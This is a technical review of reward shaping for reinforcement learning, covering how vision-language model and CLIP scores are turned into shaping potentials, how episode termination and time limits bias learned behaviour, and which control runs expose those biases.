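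## How well does a model's score work as a shaping potential?

A designer who uses a model's score as a potential doesn't need to get its sign, offset or scale right, as long as the shaping formula uses the agent's discount factor γ and the potential is zero at termination. Only experiments can show how much a real model's score speeds up learning.

### From comparisons to a potential

Müller and Kudenko's *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* presents VLM-PBRS, which builds a potential from the answers of a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts pictures. Besides the task's own reward, the method needs only pictures of the robot and a short goal such as "Open a drawer." It works as follows:

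1. For the first 10,000 steps, the robot learns from the task reward alone while the program stores pictures.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of stored pictures and asks the vision-language model which picture is closer to the goal. The model can also answer that there is no difference.
3. A separate neural network learns to give each picture a score f that agrees with these answers.
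4. The program turns f into a potential and recalculates the shaping rewards for the robot's stored experience. The robot then continues learning.

Over a million steps this takes about 5,000 comparisons. The network treats the probability that picture i is better than picture j as

exp(fᵢ) / (exp(fᵢ) + exp(fⱼ))

As in CLIP's training objective, only the difference between the scores matters, so f has no natural zero and no upper limit. The potential of an ordinary state is

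Φ = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−f))

and the potential of a terminal state is 0. The fraction 1/(1 + exp(−f)), called a sigmoid, squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. An offset in f can't change the best policy, but it can weaken the guidance. Scores of −1 and 1 become potentials of 0.24 and 0.66. If the network had added 5 to both, the potentials would be 0.88 and 0.90.

The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1. If reaching the goal ended the episode, the last step would earn 1 − Φ(s), which is at least 0.1. With a factor of 2, the state before the goal could have a potential of 1.8, and the step into the goal would earn −0.8. Going to the goal would still be the best policy, but the robot would receive a penalty the first time it got there and might learn to stay away. This limit on the potential follows from Müller and Kudenko's earlier analysis of when the first update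 favors success.

### Results with unreliable labels

Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs each. Four tasks came from Meta-World, where the arm handles an object on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen, where many other objects are in view. They used small vision-language models: Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for Franka Kitchen.

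The test of label accuracy used 100 pictures per task from expert runs, and the model compared every pair in both orders. Always choosing the second picture would be right 49.5 per cent of the time.

| Task | Label accuracy | Learning with the potential, compared with the task reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 0.594 | faster, and faster than with a hand-written reward |
| Open a window | 0.547 | faster |
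| Open a door | 0.485 | slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 0.477 | slightly better |
| Open a microwave | 0.753 | faster |
| Turn on a burner | 0.702 | faster |
| Flip a light switch | 0.604 | faster |

The kitchen tasks had the most accurate labels, but they were harder to explore than the Meta-World tasks, so the robot learned them more slowly and less reliably. Label accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of learning speed across different tasks.

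In the window task, Ovis2 had an accuracy of only 0.547 and chose the second picture in 9,361 of 10,000 comparisons. The counts imply that when it chose the first picture, it was right about 90 per cent of the time. During training the pairs come in random order, so the habitual answers tend to contradict one another and cancel out. The few informed answers then shape the score, which can be useful despite the low accuracy. In the drawer task, the same calculation implies that Ovis2 was right only about a third of the time when it chose the first picture, so its informed answers mostly favoured the wrong picture.

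For comparison, Müller and Kudenko also added the learned score directly to the task reward. This version uses RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns a reward from the same kind of picture comparisons. Adding the score directly helped about as much as using it as a potential in the window and microwave tasks, but led to worse policies in the button, burner and light-switch tasks. The potential version did no worse than the task reward alone in any of the seven tasks, including the two where the labels were no better than chance.

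Five runs is a small sample for this comparison. With the task reward alone, a run either found the goal by luck and then learned quickly, or never found it and earned nothing, so the average depends heavily on how many runs found the goal.

A further experiment on the door task, with 20 runs per setting, replaced the vision-language model with a program that took the correct labels and reversed a chosen share of them. Learning sped up when at least 60 per cent of the labels were correct. When fewer than half were correct, the robot tended to learn more slowly at first than with the task reward alone. It still learned the task when every label was wrong, and all the shaped versions eventually did better than the unshaped one.

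Müller and Kudenko suggest that even wrong labels may have made exploration more efficient. One possible reason is that the potential is positive in every ordinary state, whether the labels are right or wrong. By Wiewiora's equivalence, it therefore acts roughly like high starting estimates, which encourage exploration. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

Episodes in these tasks could not end early. Each lasted 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in the kitchen, and the robot received a reward of 1 for every step the object was in its goal position. The study therefore tests the effect of wrong labels, but hardly tests the rule about terminal potentials. With γ = 0.99, leaving the last potential in place would have changed an episode's return by at most 0.006 in Meta-World and 0.054 in the kitchen, while a robot that reached the goal after 50 steps and stayed there would have a return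 above 50.

### What would carry over to a CLIP score

VLM-PBRS learns its score from comparisons, so its label accuracies and learning speeds don't predict how a raw CLIP cosine would perform. The protection against wrong scores still applies, because the theorem allows any function of the state as the potential. A cosine would also be simpler to use in one way, because CLIP stays fixed and the program wouldn't have to recalculate old shaping rewards.

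The narrow band of CLIP scores would make the guidance weak. Suppose the walking robot's score rises evenly from 0.20 to 0.30 over 20 steps. A step from 0.250 to 0.255 earns a shaping reward of

0.99 × 0.255 − 0.250 = 0.00245

The score rises by 0.005, but discounting removes about half of the benefit. Rescaling the band with Φ = 0.9 × (s − 0.20)/0.10 raises the reward for the same step to 0.040. This is safe as long as the terminal potential stays at zero.

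Stretching the score also enlarges its errors. If a shadow lowers the score by 0.01, the potential falls by 0.09, which is more than the reward for two good steps. The robot gets the same amount back when the shadow disappears, so the error cancels over the episode. But it can still mislead a robot that learns from single steps.

Some errors come from using a single picture. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a robot must pick up several objects in turn, its first and second picks may look nearly identical. A picture-based potential would then drop back after the first object, although the robot had made progress. Such a score could discourage the robot from starting on the second object if used as a reward, but would only slow learning if used as a potential.

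### World Potential Model

Zhao and colleagues apply a similar idea to language-model agents that act through text. The tasks come from ALFWorld, which has household chores such as cleaning a cup, and ScienceWorld, which has school science experiments. For each task, a language model reads one successful run and writes 4 to 10 intermediate milestones, each with a value between 0 and 1. In one example, finding the cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. During training, a frozen model, Qwen3-VL-32B, judges which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's value becomes the potential.

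Zhao and colleagues compared these judgements with progress measured by the simulators. Qwen3-VL-32B identified the right milestone in 87 per cent of cases in ALFWorld and 70 per cent in ScienceWorld. It was more accurate at identifying which of two situations was further along, with 93 per cent correct in ALFWorld and 95 per cent in ScienceWorld.

The reward adds γΦ′ − Φ to a success reward of 10, where Φ and Φ′ are the potentials before and after an action and γ is 0.99. But when the program adds up later rewards, it discounts them by 0.9405 per step instead of 0.99. The potentials therefore don't cancel. One can split the added reward into two parts:

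0.99Φ′ − Φ = (0.9405Φ′ − Φ) + 0.0495Φ′

The part in brackets is proper shaping for a discount factor of 0.9405. The remainder adds about a twentieth of the potential to the agent's reward at every step, much as a small raw score would. Zhao and colleagues do this deliberately to favour agents that make progress early and keep it, and they state that the result isn't policy-invariant shaping.

They also depart from the terminal rule. When an episode ends, the potential is set to 1 after a success and otherwise stays at its last value. Suppose an agent has a potential of 0.6, is ten steps from success, and could end the episode immediately by taking a wrong action. Ending it would be better only if the agent's chance of success were below about 2 per cent and failure meant staying at 0.6 indefinitely. The distortion is small because the success reward is ten times the potential's whole range.

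The method raised success rates in all six comparisons with GRPO, a training method that gave every action in an attempt the same credit, based only on the final outcome:

| Trained model | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with potentials | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.90 | 60.50 | 51.56 | 55.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.70 | 72.10 | 66.40 | 74.73 |
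| Qwen3-4B | 48.43 | 53.64 | 42.96 | 46.09 |

The gains range from 3.13 to 8.33 percentage points, and each figure is the average of three runs. The ALFWorld test has 134 tasks, so the smallest gain there, 3.4 points, is between four and five tasks. The new version also makes two changes at once, adding potentials and giving each action its own credit. A version that used exact shaping and gave each action its own credit would show whether the departure from the theorem helps.

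### Other rewards based on score differences

Tan and colleagues use a reward of γΦ′ − Φ, plus 1 when the task is complete. Here Φ is a trained model's estimate of progress from 0 to 1, Φ′ is the estimate at the next step, and γ is the discount factor. Without γ, as in Fan and colleagues' progress reward for Minecraft, the agent would also receive (1 − γ)Φ′ at every step. Tan and colleagues conclude that the agent would then stop where Φ is high rather than finish the task.

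This conclusion is too strong for episodes that can end. If the last potential isn't reset to zero, an agent that ends the episode keeps exactly as much as it would have collected by staying at the same potential forever. It then loses nothing by finishing, though it has little reason to do so.

Stopping short of the goal is better for the robot when the last stage is risky. Suppose a robot holding a peg above a hole has a potential of 0.9. If it tries to insert the peg, it is equally likely to reach 1.0 or to knock the part away and stay at 0.6. Ignoring discounting, trying changes its potential by −0.10 on average, so waiting is better. A success reward of 1 would add 0.5 to the value of trying.

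When Tan and colleagues removed the policy-invariant shaping on three real robot tasks, average success fell from 85.0 to 41.3 per cent, and the robot settled for states that were nearly good enough. They don't say whether this version kept the success reward. If it didn't, that could explain part of the fall. In simulation, the full method learned faster than the success reward alone and ended at about the same level, as one would hope with a potential. It reached 81.0 per cent success, compared with 79.9 per cent, and needed about 30 per cent fewer attempts to get close to its final level.

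Their proof of policy invariance assumes the episode never ends, and they state no rule for terminal potentials. This omission matters more here than in World Potential Model because the success reward is no larger than the potential's range. For example, a robot might be at a potential of 0.6, ten steps from success, with the discount factor of 0.98 that they used on real robots. If a safety stop ended the episode and left the potential at 0.6, triggering the stop would be better than continuing whenever the chance of success was below about 36 per cent. If the terminal potential were zero, continuing would be better with any chance of success.

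*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model called VLAC to predict the change in progress between two pictures directly. The prediction is the reward, without a discount factor or a rule for termination. Adding the discount factor γ wouldn't restore the guarantee, because VLAC's predictions measure progress as a share of the task that remains and so aren't differences in any single potential. In a 20-step task, a perfect prediction is 0.10 for moving from step 10 to step 11 and −0.11 for moving back. For the last step it is 1.00. Perfect predictions for all 20 steps add up to 3.60, although a direct comparison of the first and last pictures gives 1.00.

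With perfect predictions, a robot loses reward by rocking back and forth. A real model may detect advances more readily than retreats, in which case rocking could gain reward. On one set of videos of human hands, VLAC's progress estimates had a correlation of only 0.05 with the order of the frames when the videos ran forwards, and 0.48 when they ran backwards. The training labels are also zero when the two pictures differ by less than 1 per cent, so a robot might retreat slowly without losing reward and then earn reward for a quick advance.

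Zhai and colleagues don't report such loops. On four real robot tasks, a policy that had already learned from nearly 100 human-controlled runs improved from about 30 to about 90 per cent success within 200 attempts. A reward can work well without the guarantee, but the designer has to check the robot's behaviour for each task.

*Agentic-VLA* (2026) uses VLAC to compare the first and last images of each sub-goal, then takes a weighted sum of the results. Moving back and forth within a sub-goal earns no extra reward, because only those two images count. But a robot can still collect most of the reward by nearly completing every sub-goal, and the weights change how much each sub-goal contributes.

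| Method | γ in the difference | Potential at termination | Source of the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-PBRS | yes | 0 | simulator |
| World Potential Model (Zhao and colleagues) | yes, but a smaller discount for returns | 1 after success, otherwise the last value | simulator |
| Robo-Dopamine (Tan and colleagues) | yes | no rule stated | the progress model itself |
| VLAC (Zhai and colleagues) | no | no rule stated | none besides predicted progress |
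| *Agentic-VLA* | no | no rule stated | none in the reward formula |

Only VLM-PBRS meets both conditions of the theorem, and its experiments had no early endings.

### Why a potential cannot replace the task reward

Exact shaping requires a task reward that the designer already trusts. If the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of −Φ(s₀), so a robot that opens the door, one that breaks it and one that never moves are all rated equally.

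Such a robot might still appear to learn at first, because the potential acts like a set of starting estimates of return and would lead the robot towards pictures with high scores. With more training, its estimates would approach the true returns, which give it no reason to prefer one action over another. A designer who stopped training early could mistake the early behaviour for success.

This makes potentials less useful in the tasks where CLIP rewards are most attractive. In Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid task, for example, the CLIP score was the only reward for kneeling. Turning that score into a potential would protect against a bad offset, but would also remove the robot's only incentive to kneel. Someone would have to supply another reward, perhaps by judging the final pose.

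Judging success is easier than scoring every frame. According to the survey of progress rewards, a success detector makes one yes-or-no decision, whereas a progress model has to place each frame within a longer task. Shaping lets a designer use a rough score for guidance and reserve careful checking for the success signal.

Tan and colleagues automate that signal by giving a success reward when their model's progress estimate reaches 0.95. This saves human labour, but an error in the estimate can now affect both the shaping reward and the success reward. Suppose the model also gives 0.95 to a near miss that takes 15 steps, while real success takes 20. With γ = 0.99, the near miss earns a discounted success reward of 0.87 and the real success earns 0.83. Exact shaping preserves this ranking, so the robot maximises its reward by stopping at the near miss.

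Training data may also be least clear for near misses. VLAC detects when a task is done and estimates how much progress the robot has made. Zhai and colleagues trained it to answer "no" for frames from the first 80 per cent of a successful run and "yes" for frames from the last 5 per cent. They left the frames in between unlabelled because they couldn't tell exactly when each task had been completed.

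## How should the end of an episode be handled and tested?

When the similarity score is the whole reward, there is no separate task reward for shaping to preserve, so the designer must decide what the agent receives after an episode ends. Kobayashi (2023) points out in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* that common software libraries assume a value of zero, which is neutral only if the rewards average zero. The designer can instead prevent early endings, keep counting the last score, or give each kind of ending its own reward.

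### Running every episode to the same length

Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps. A robot that falls lies in view of the camera until the episode ends, and a robot that goes through the door stands on the other side. If frames of the fallen robot score 0.20, walking frames 0.25 and frames beyond the door 0.30, the returns under r = s are 18.11 for FINISH, 15.85 for STALL and 12.68 for CRASH. Under r = s − 1, each return is 63.40 lower, so FINISH is still the best plan.

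The imitation library's documentation gives another reason to use fixed-length episodes. Someone has to design the condition that ends an episode by hand, and that condition reveals information about the task. In CartPole and MountainCar, an algorithm that learns rewards can succeed by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward". An algorithm that chose the sign by tossing a coin would therefore solve each task half the time. Kostrikov and colleagues learn a reward for the absorbing state, which removes the bias towards one sign, but every algorithm can still exploit the information in the ending condition.

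By default the library raises an error if a programmer tries to train any of three reward-learning methods on episodes of varying length. It makes no such check for behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps. A programmer can switch the check off, and the documentation gives three situations where that may be appropriate:

- studying the bias itself, for example by comparing fixed and varying lengths
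- checking that the software still runs
- training a complex behaviour with a trivial ending condition, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls over

In the last case, the documentation asks researchers to disclose the ending condition prominently.

A fixed episode length doesn't help if the extra steps all have a reward of zero. The *Utilities* page of seals describes a wrapper that replaces termination with an absorbing state. By default, the wrapper repeats the last observation but returns a reward of 0. If the program computes the similarity score from the repeated picture, the robot keeps earning that picture's score. If it computes the score before applying the wrapper, the robot earns 0 after a fall, as if the episode had terminated, even though every episode in the log has the same length.

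Fixed lengths also waste time, since a simulator spends most of a failed episode on a robot that can do nothing useful. On a real robot, fixed lengths may be impossible. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) defines a fall as a loss of balance that ends the episode, and notes that a fall can damage the robot and can't be undone with a reset as it can in a simulator. In its method, a second controller takes over when the robot leaves a safe region and brings it back upright. In simulations of three robots, this reduced training falls by factors of 21 to 255 compared with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. More episodes could then run to their time limit, but the method needs a recovery controller that already works. On one of the robots, 8.7 per cent of the interventions still ended in a fall, so the designer still needs a rule for scoring falls.

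### Carrying the last score forward

The program can stop the robot and continue the arithmetic without it. It treats the last picture as if the robot went on seeing it for ever, which gives the absorbing state a value of

V = s_T / (1 − γ)

where s_T is the last picture's score. The program adds γ times this value to the last ordinary reward. With a score of 0.25 for walking, 0.30 for the picture at the goal and 0.20 for the fall, the returns for γ = 0.99 are

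FINISH: 0.25 × 18.21 + 0.99²⁰ × 0.30/0.01 = 29.09

STALL: 0.25/0.01 = 25

CRASH: 0.20/0.01 = 20

With r = s − 1, the returns become −70.91, −75 and −80. Every plan now receives a reward at infinitely many steps, so an offset of c adds 100c to each return without changing their order.

FINISH now beats STALL only because the goal picture scores higher than the walking frames. If the robot could get 0.30 by standing just in front of the door, it would gain nothing by going through. If the camera saw only a blank wall beyond the door and that picture scored 0.24, FINISH would return 24.18 and the robot would do better to stall.

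If the episode ends on its first step, any error in the last score is multiplied by 100 in the return. An error of 0.04, the standard deviation of Neece and colleagues' matched roadwork pictures, would change the return for CRASH by 4. A stalling robot sees many pictures, so the errors in its scores partly cancel. If they were independent from frame to frame, the standard deviation of its return would be only about 0.28. Random errors at the end would also average out over many episodes, though they would make learning noisier. Systematic errors would not average out, and an agent in training is likely to find them. For example, a fall that scored 0.30 would return 30 and become the best plan.

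A simulator can make such errors more likely by stopping the robot before it has finished falling. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) uses the Hopper task, in which an episode ends when the robot drops below a height of 0.7 metres. The last picture shows a leaning or crouching robot, which a vision model could score as a deliberate pose. Letting the simulator run for another second before taking the picture would show where the robot ends up. The program must also take the picture before the simulator resets the scene, or it will carry forward the score of the next episode's first frame.

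The last picture matters more as the discount factor approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the 20 walking frames contribute 4.55 of FINISH's return of 29.09. At γ = 0.999, they contribute 4.95 of 299.01, so nearly all of the return depends on the last picture. At γ = 1, the carried value is infinite.

Software that clips rewards can also remove the difference between success and failure on the last step. The last reward is 29.95 for FINISH and 20 for CRASH, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary step. By default, Stable-Baselines3's VecNormalize divides rewards by a standard deviation and then clips them at 10. If that deviation is below 2, FINISH and CRASH both give a last reward of 10.

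*LS-IQ* (2023), which learns from demonstrations, uses the same closed-form formula for the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues found the single one-time reward unstable, but theirs came from a reward that kept changing during training. With CLIP, the one-time reward for a given image stays the same, although its size could still make learning unstable.

### Giving each ending its own reward

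If the program can tell success from failure, it can ignore the last score and assign a value to each ending. When every ordinary step has the same reward r and the agent's actions have predictable results, longer episodes have higher returns if the value of termination is below r/(1 − γ), and shorter episodes do if it is above. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 25 for a reward of 0.25 and −75 for a reward of −0.75. The usual termination value of zero is below the first threshold, which causes survival bias, and above the second, which causes termination bias.

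When ordinary rewards vary between r_min and r_max, the designer can be safe by choosing

value of success > r_max/(1 − γ)

value of failure < r_min/(1 − γ)

with a small margin for the frame on which the episode ends. An agent that never finishes can't earn more than the first limit, and one that stays out of trouble can't earn less than the second. For scores between 0.20 and 0.30, the limits are 30 and 20 under r = s, and −70 and −80 under r = s − 1. A value of 31 for success and −81 for failure would therefore work for every offset from −1 to 0, provided that the robot can control which ending it reaches.

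The offset matters again when success is uncertain. Suppose the robot can either stall or walk for 20 steps and then get through the door or fall. With the values 31 and −81, trying is better than stalling only if the chance of success is above 95 per cent under r = s, or above about 5 per cent under r = s − 1. These values prevent deliberate stalling and crashing, but the offset still determines how much risk the robot takes. With carried scores of 0.30 and 0.20, the required chance is 50 per cent for every offset.

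Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend working out such indifference points before training and comparing them with the risk that people would accept. This is one of the first three of the eight checks they propose. In their review of 19 publications on autonomous driving, most of the reward functions failed each of those three checks.

Current systems often have several terminal rewards. *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026) lists 400 for reaching the goal, −40 for running out of time, −10 if the robot's body touches the surroundings and −50 if it gets stuck, plus a penalty of 0.5 per step. The large success reward strongly encourages the robot to reach the goal. But if it can't, touching a wall brings a smaller penalty than timing out or getting stuck, other rewards aside. A designer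 should therefore compare the failure penalties with one another as well as with the success reward.

Explicit rewards also depend on the detector that assigns them. *VLAW* (2026) asks a vision-language model whether a recorded robot run succeeded. The model's plain yes-or-no answers produced too many false successes, so *VLAW* accepts a run only if the model's probability for "yes" exceeds 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled runs, this threshold substantially reduced false successes. A stricter threshold can also reject real successes, and the robot would then get no reward for repeating them.

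In Kobayashi's own remedy, which needs no detector, the learning program deliberately assigns a low value to whatever follows an ending, but lowers it less if the robot seems to have settled into a steady state. He tested this on a double pendulum whose episode ends when it falls over. The original reward is positive and at most 10 per step. In a second version, he subtracted 10 from every reward to make them all negative. The table gives the average return on the original scale over 12 training runs, for one algorithm based on PPO and another based on SAC.

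| Value assigned after the end | PPO, positive | PPO, negative | SAC, positive | SAC, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,500.9 | 35.6 | 8,662.3 | 35.5 |
| The program's own estimate | 1,030.8 | 61.2 | 9,357.1 | 6,442.9 |
| Deliberately low | 8,002.7 | 6,019.9 | 9,358.4 | 8,132.1 |

When rewards were negative and the value after the end of an episode was set to zero, the pendulum fell after about four steps with every algorithm Kobayashi used. He saw the same fault in a real robot with five flexible joints that had to swing from a bar. Its rewards were always negative, and the program stopped the episode if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. With the value after the end set to zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. With the deliberately low value, it learned to swing and kept the current down. He ran each version three times.

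The method also lowers the value of successful endings. Kobayashi accepts this because an agent that keeps exploring after a success does less harm than one that repeats a failure. But for the door robot under r = s, a low value at the doorway would further encourage stalling.

### What to do at a time limit

None of these values should apply automatically when a clock stops the robot. Pardo and colleagues distinguish two cases. In a task that really does have a deadline, the time limit is part of the task, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. If the limit exists only to give the agent varied practice, the program should estimate what the agent could still have earned. After each step, the program moves its estimate for the previous state towards

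r at termination

r + γv(s′) otherwise, including at truncation

where v(s′) is its estimate of the return from the new state s′. For a robot that stalls under r = s, the second line gives 0.25 + 0.99 × 25 = 25. A program that treats the time limit as termination uses 0.25 instead.

This mistake can bring the bias back even if the designer handles terminations correctly. The table uses the carried-forward scores from above and a 100-step limit, which only STALL reaches.

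| Reward | Counted after the time limit | FINISH | STALL | CRASH | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | nothing | 29.09 | 15.85 | 20 | FINISH |
| s − 1 | nothing | −70.91 | −47.55 | −80 | STALL |
| s | estimated future rewards | 29.09 | 25 | 20 | FINISH |
| s − 1 | estimated future rewards | −70.91 | −75 | −80 | FINISH |

With negative rewards, the time limit ends penalties that would otherwise continue forever, so the robot gains by waiting for it. With positive rewards, FINISH still scores highest, but falling now scores higher than stalling, so a robot that can't reach the door would do better to fall deliberately.

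Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* page traces many such mistakes to the single "done" signal, which older versions returned whenever an episode ended. Since version 0.26, Gymnasium has reported termination and truncation separately, and a program should leave out the estimate of future reward only after termination. Gymnasium's examples of truncation include a robot going out of bounds, which a robot can learn to do. If the program left out the estimate there too, leaving the area would be as attractive under s − 1 as falling over.

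The opposite mistake is to add the estimate after a real termination. The agent never acts from a fallen position, so it collects no experience that could correct the estimate there. In Kobayashi's pendulum tests, adding the estimate after termination worked fairly well with SAC and badly with PPO.

Pardo and colleagues tested both of their recommendations with PPO. When they told a simulated Hopper how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline to gain extra distance. That behaviour suits a timed race but not a robot that must keep going. When they instead added the estimate at the time limit, Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps after training on episodes of a few hundred. With γ = 1 and neither correction, the agent learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying alive.

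If all episodes run to the same limit, counting nothing after it doesn't distort the ranking of plans, because every plan loses the same number of steps. But identical pictures then have different values at step 5 and step 95. The program should either tell the agent how much time remains or add the estimated value of what follows the limit.

The right shaping potential at truncation depends on what the program counts after the time limit. If it counts nothing, the potential should be zero, which is Müller and Kudenko's rule. If it adds an estimate of the later return, the ordinary potential is right, and *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* keeps it. With a last potential of 0.30 and γ = 0.99, the wrong choice makes the last target 0.297 too high in the first case and 0.297 too low in the second.

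### Small tasks that expose the bias

*DERAIL* includes two tasks that can test how an algorithm handles the end of an episode before it is used to train a robot. Each task has three states and lasts at most ten steps. From the first state, the agent always moves to the second. From there, it can return to the first state or move to the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every reward is 1, so the agent should keep moving between the first two states until time runs out. In EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so the agent should end the episode as soon as it can.

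Freire, Gleave and colleagues, who designed the tasks, tested three implementations of the adversarial imitation algorithm GAIL, with 15 training runs each. Two of them matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−. The third had the opposite results. A researcher who ran only one of the tasks would have concluded that some implementations worked and others didn't, although each was biased in one direction.

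A method that learns rewards from comparisons between clips performed at expert level in some runs and at random level in others. It compared clips of equal length in a task where every step has the same reward, so the comparisons gave no information about the reward, and each agent kept whatever reward its network started with.

A designer with a CLIP reward can build a similar test by showing the same picture in every state. If the last score carries forward after the episode ends, ending and continuing have equal returns, so the agent should have no preference. If the agent reliably prolongs or shortens its episodes, something else in the program favours continuing or ending, such as a bonus for random actions or a mishandled time limit.

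### Control runs on the real task

The first check on the task itself requires no training. Knox and colleagues advise comparing the returns of example runs that people can easily rank. For the door robot, these would be a success, a long stall and an early fall, scored on actual camera frames, with endings handled as they are in the training program. If the fall has the highest return, there is no reason to start training.

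Three kinds of control run can then separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of how episodes end. Each should keep the robot, the ending conditions and the learning settings the same.

1. Constant reward. Replace every score with the average score, so that r = s becomes 0.25 and r = s − 1 becomes −0.75. If the agent succeeds about as often as with the real scores, the success is no evidence that CLIP recognises the task.
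2. Shuffled scores. Give each frame a score drawn at random from those of other frames. The rewards keep their average and spread but contain no information about the picture. This also tests programs that divide by the standard deviation, which is zero for a constant reward.
3. Moved offset. Train with the real scores plus, for example, −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If the program handles endings correctly, the best policy is the same in all four versions.

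The expected behaviour of the door robot depends on what happens after termination:

| Training reward | Zero after the end | Last reward carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.25 | prolong the episode | no preference |
| Constant −0.75 | fall at once | no preference |
| Shuffled s | prolong the episode | no preference |
| Shuffled s − 1 | fall at once | no preference |
| Real s | stall | finish |
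| Real s − 1 | fall at once | finish |

Changing the offset can change the results by changing which policy is best, but a large offset can also slow learning. If no reward is counted after the episode ends, the designer can separate these causes by repeating the run with a neutral offset, which adds c on every step except the terminating one, where it adds c/(1 − γ). If the run works with the neutral offset but fails with the plain one, the likely cause is the incentive to end or prolong episodes. If both fail, the algorithm probably has trouble with the size of the rewards, including the large final one.

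Success rates alone can hide these differences, so each run should also record how long episodes last and how they end. A robot that stalls and a robot that falls both have a success rate of zero, but the first always reaches the time limit and the second stops within a few steps. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* reports an experiment in which agents had to cross a room with a strip of lava, using either the task reward alone or the task reward plus a potential based on straight-line distance. With the wider of two fields of view, agents died in 23 per cent of early training episodes without the potential and 53 per cent with it. By the end of training, most failures of the agents trained without the potential were timeouts. In 88 per cent of those timeouts the agent had not crossed the lava line, because it had learned to avoid the lava but had not learned to find the gap in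 it.

It also helps to add up the rewards separately for each outcome. In the same study, three of ten agents with a shortest-path potential never learned a simpler task without lava. Their timed-out episodes collected 2.51 to 2.77 in total, and their successful ones 2.11 to 2.14. These totals leave out discounting, so they don't contradict the shaping theorem, but they suggested that the agents might have failed because timing out earned more. The researchers then shifted the potential to reverse this difference, and two of ten agents still failed, so the higher reward for timing out couldn't be the whole explanation.
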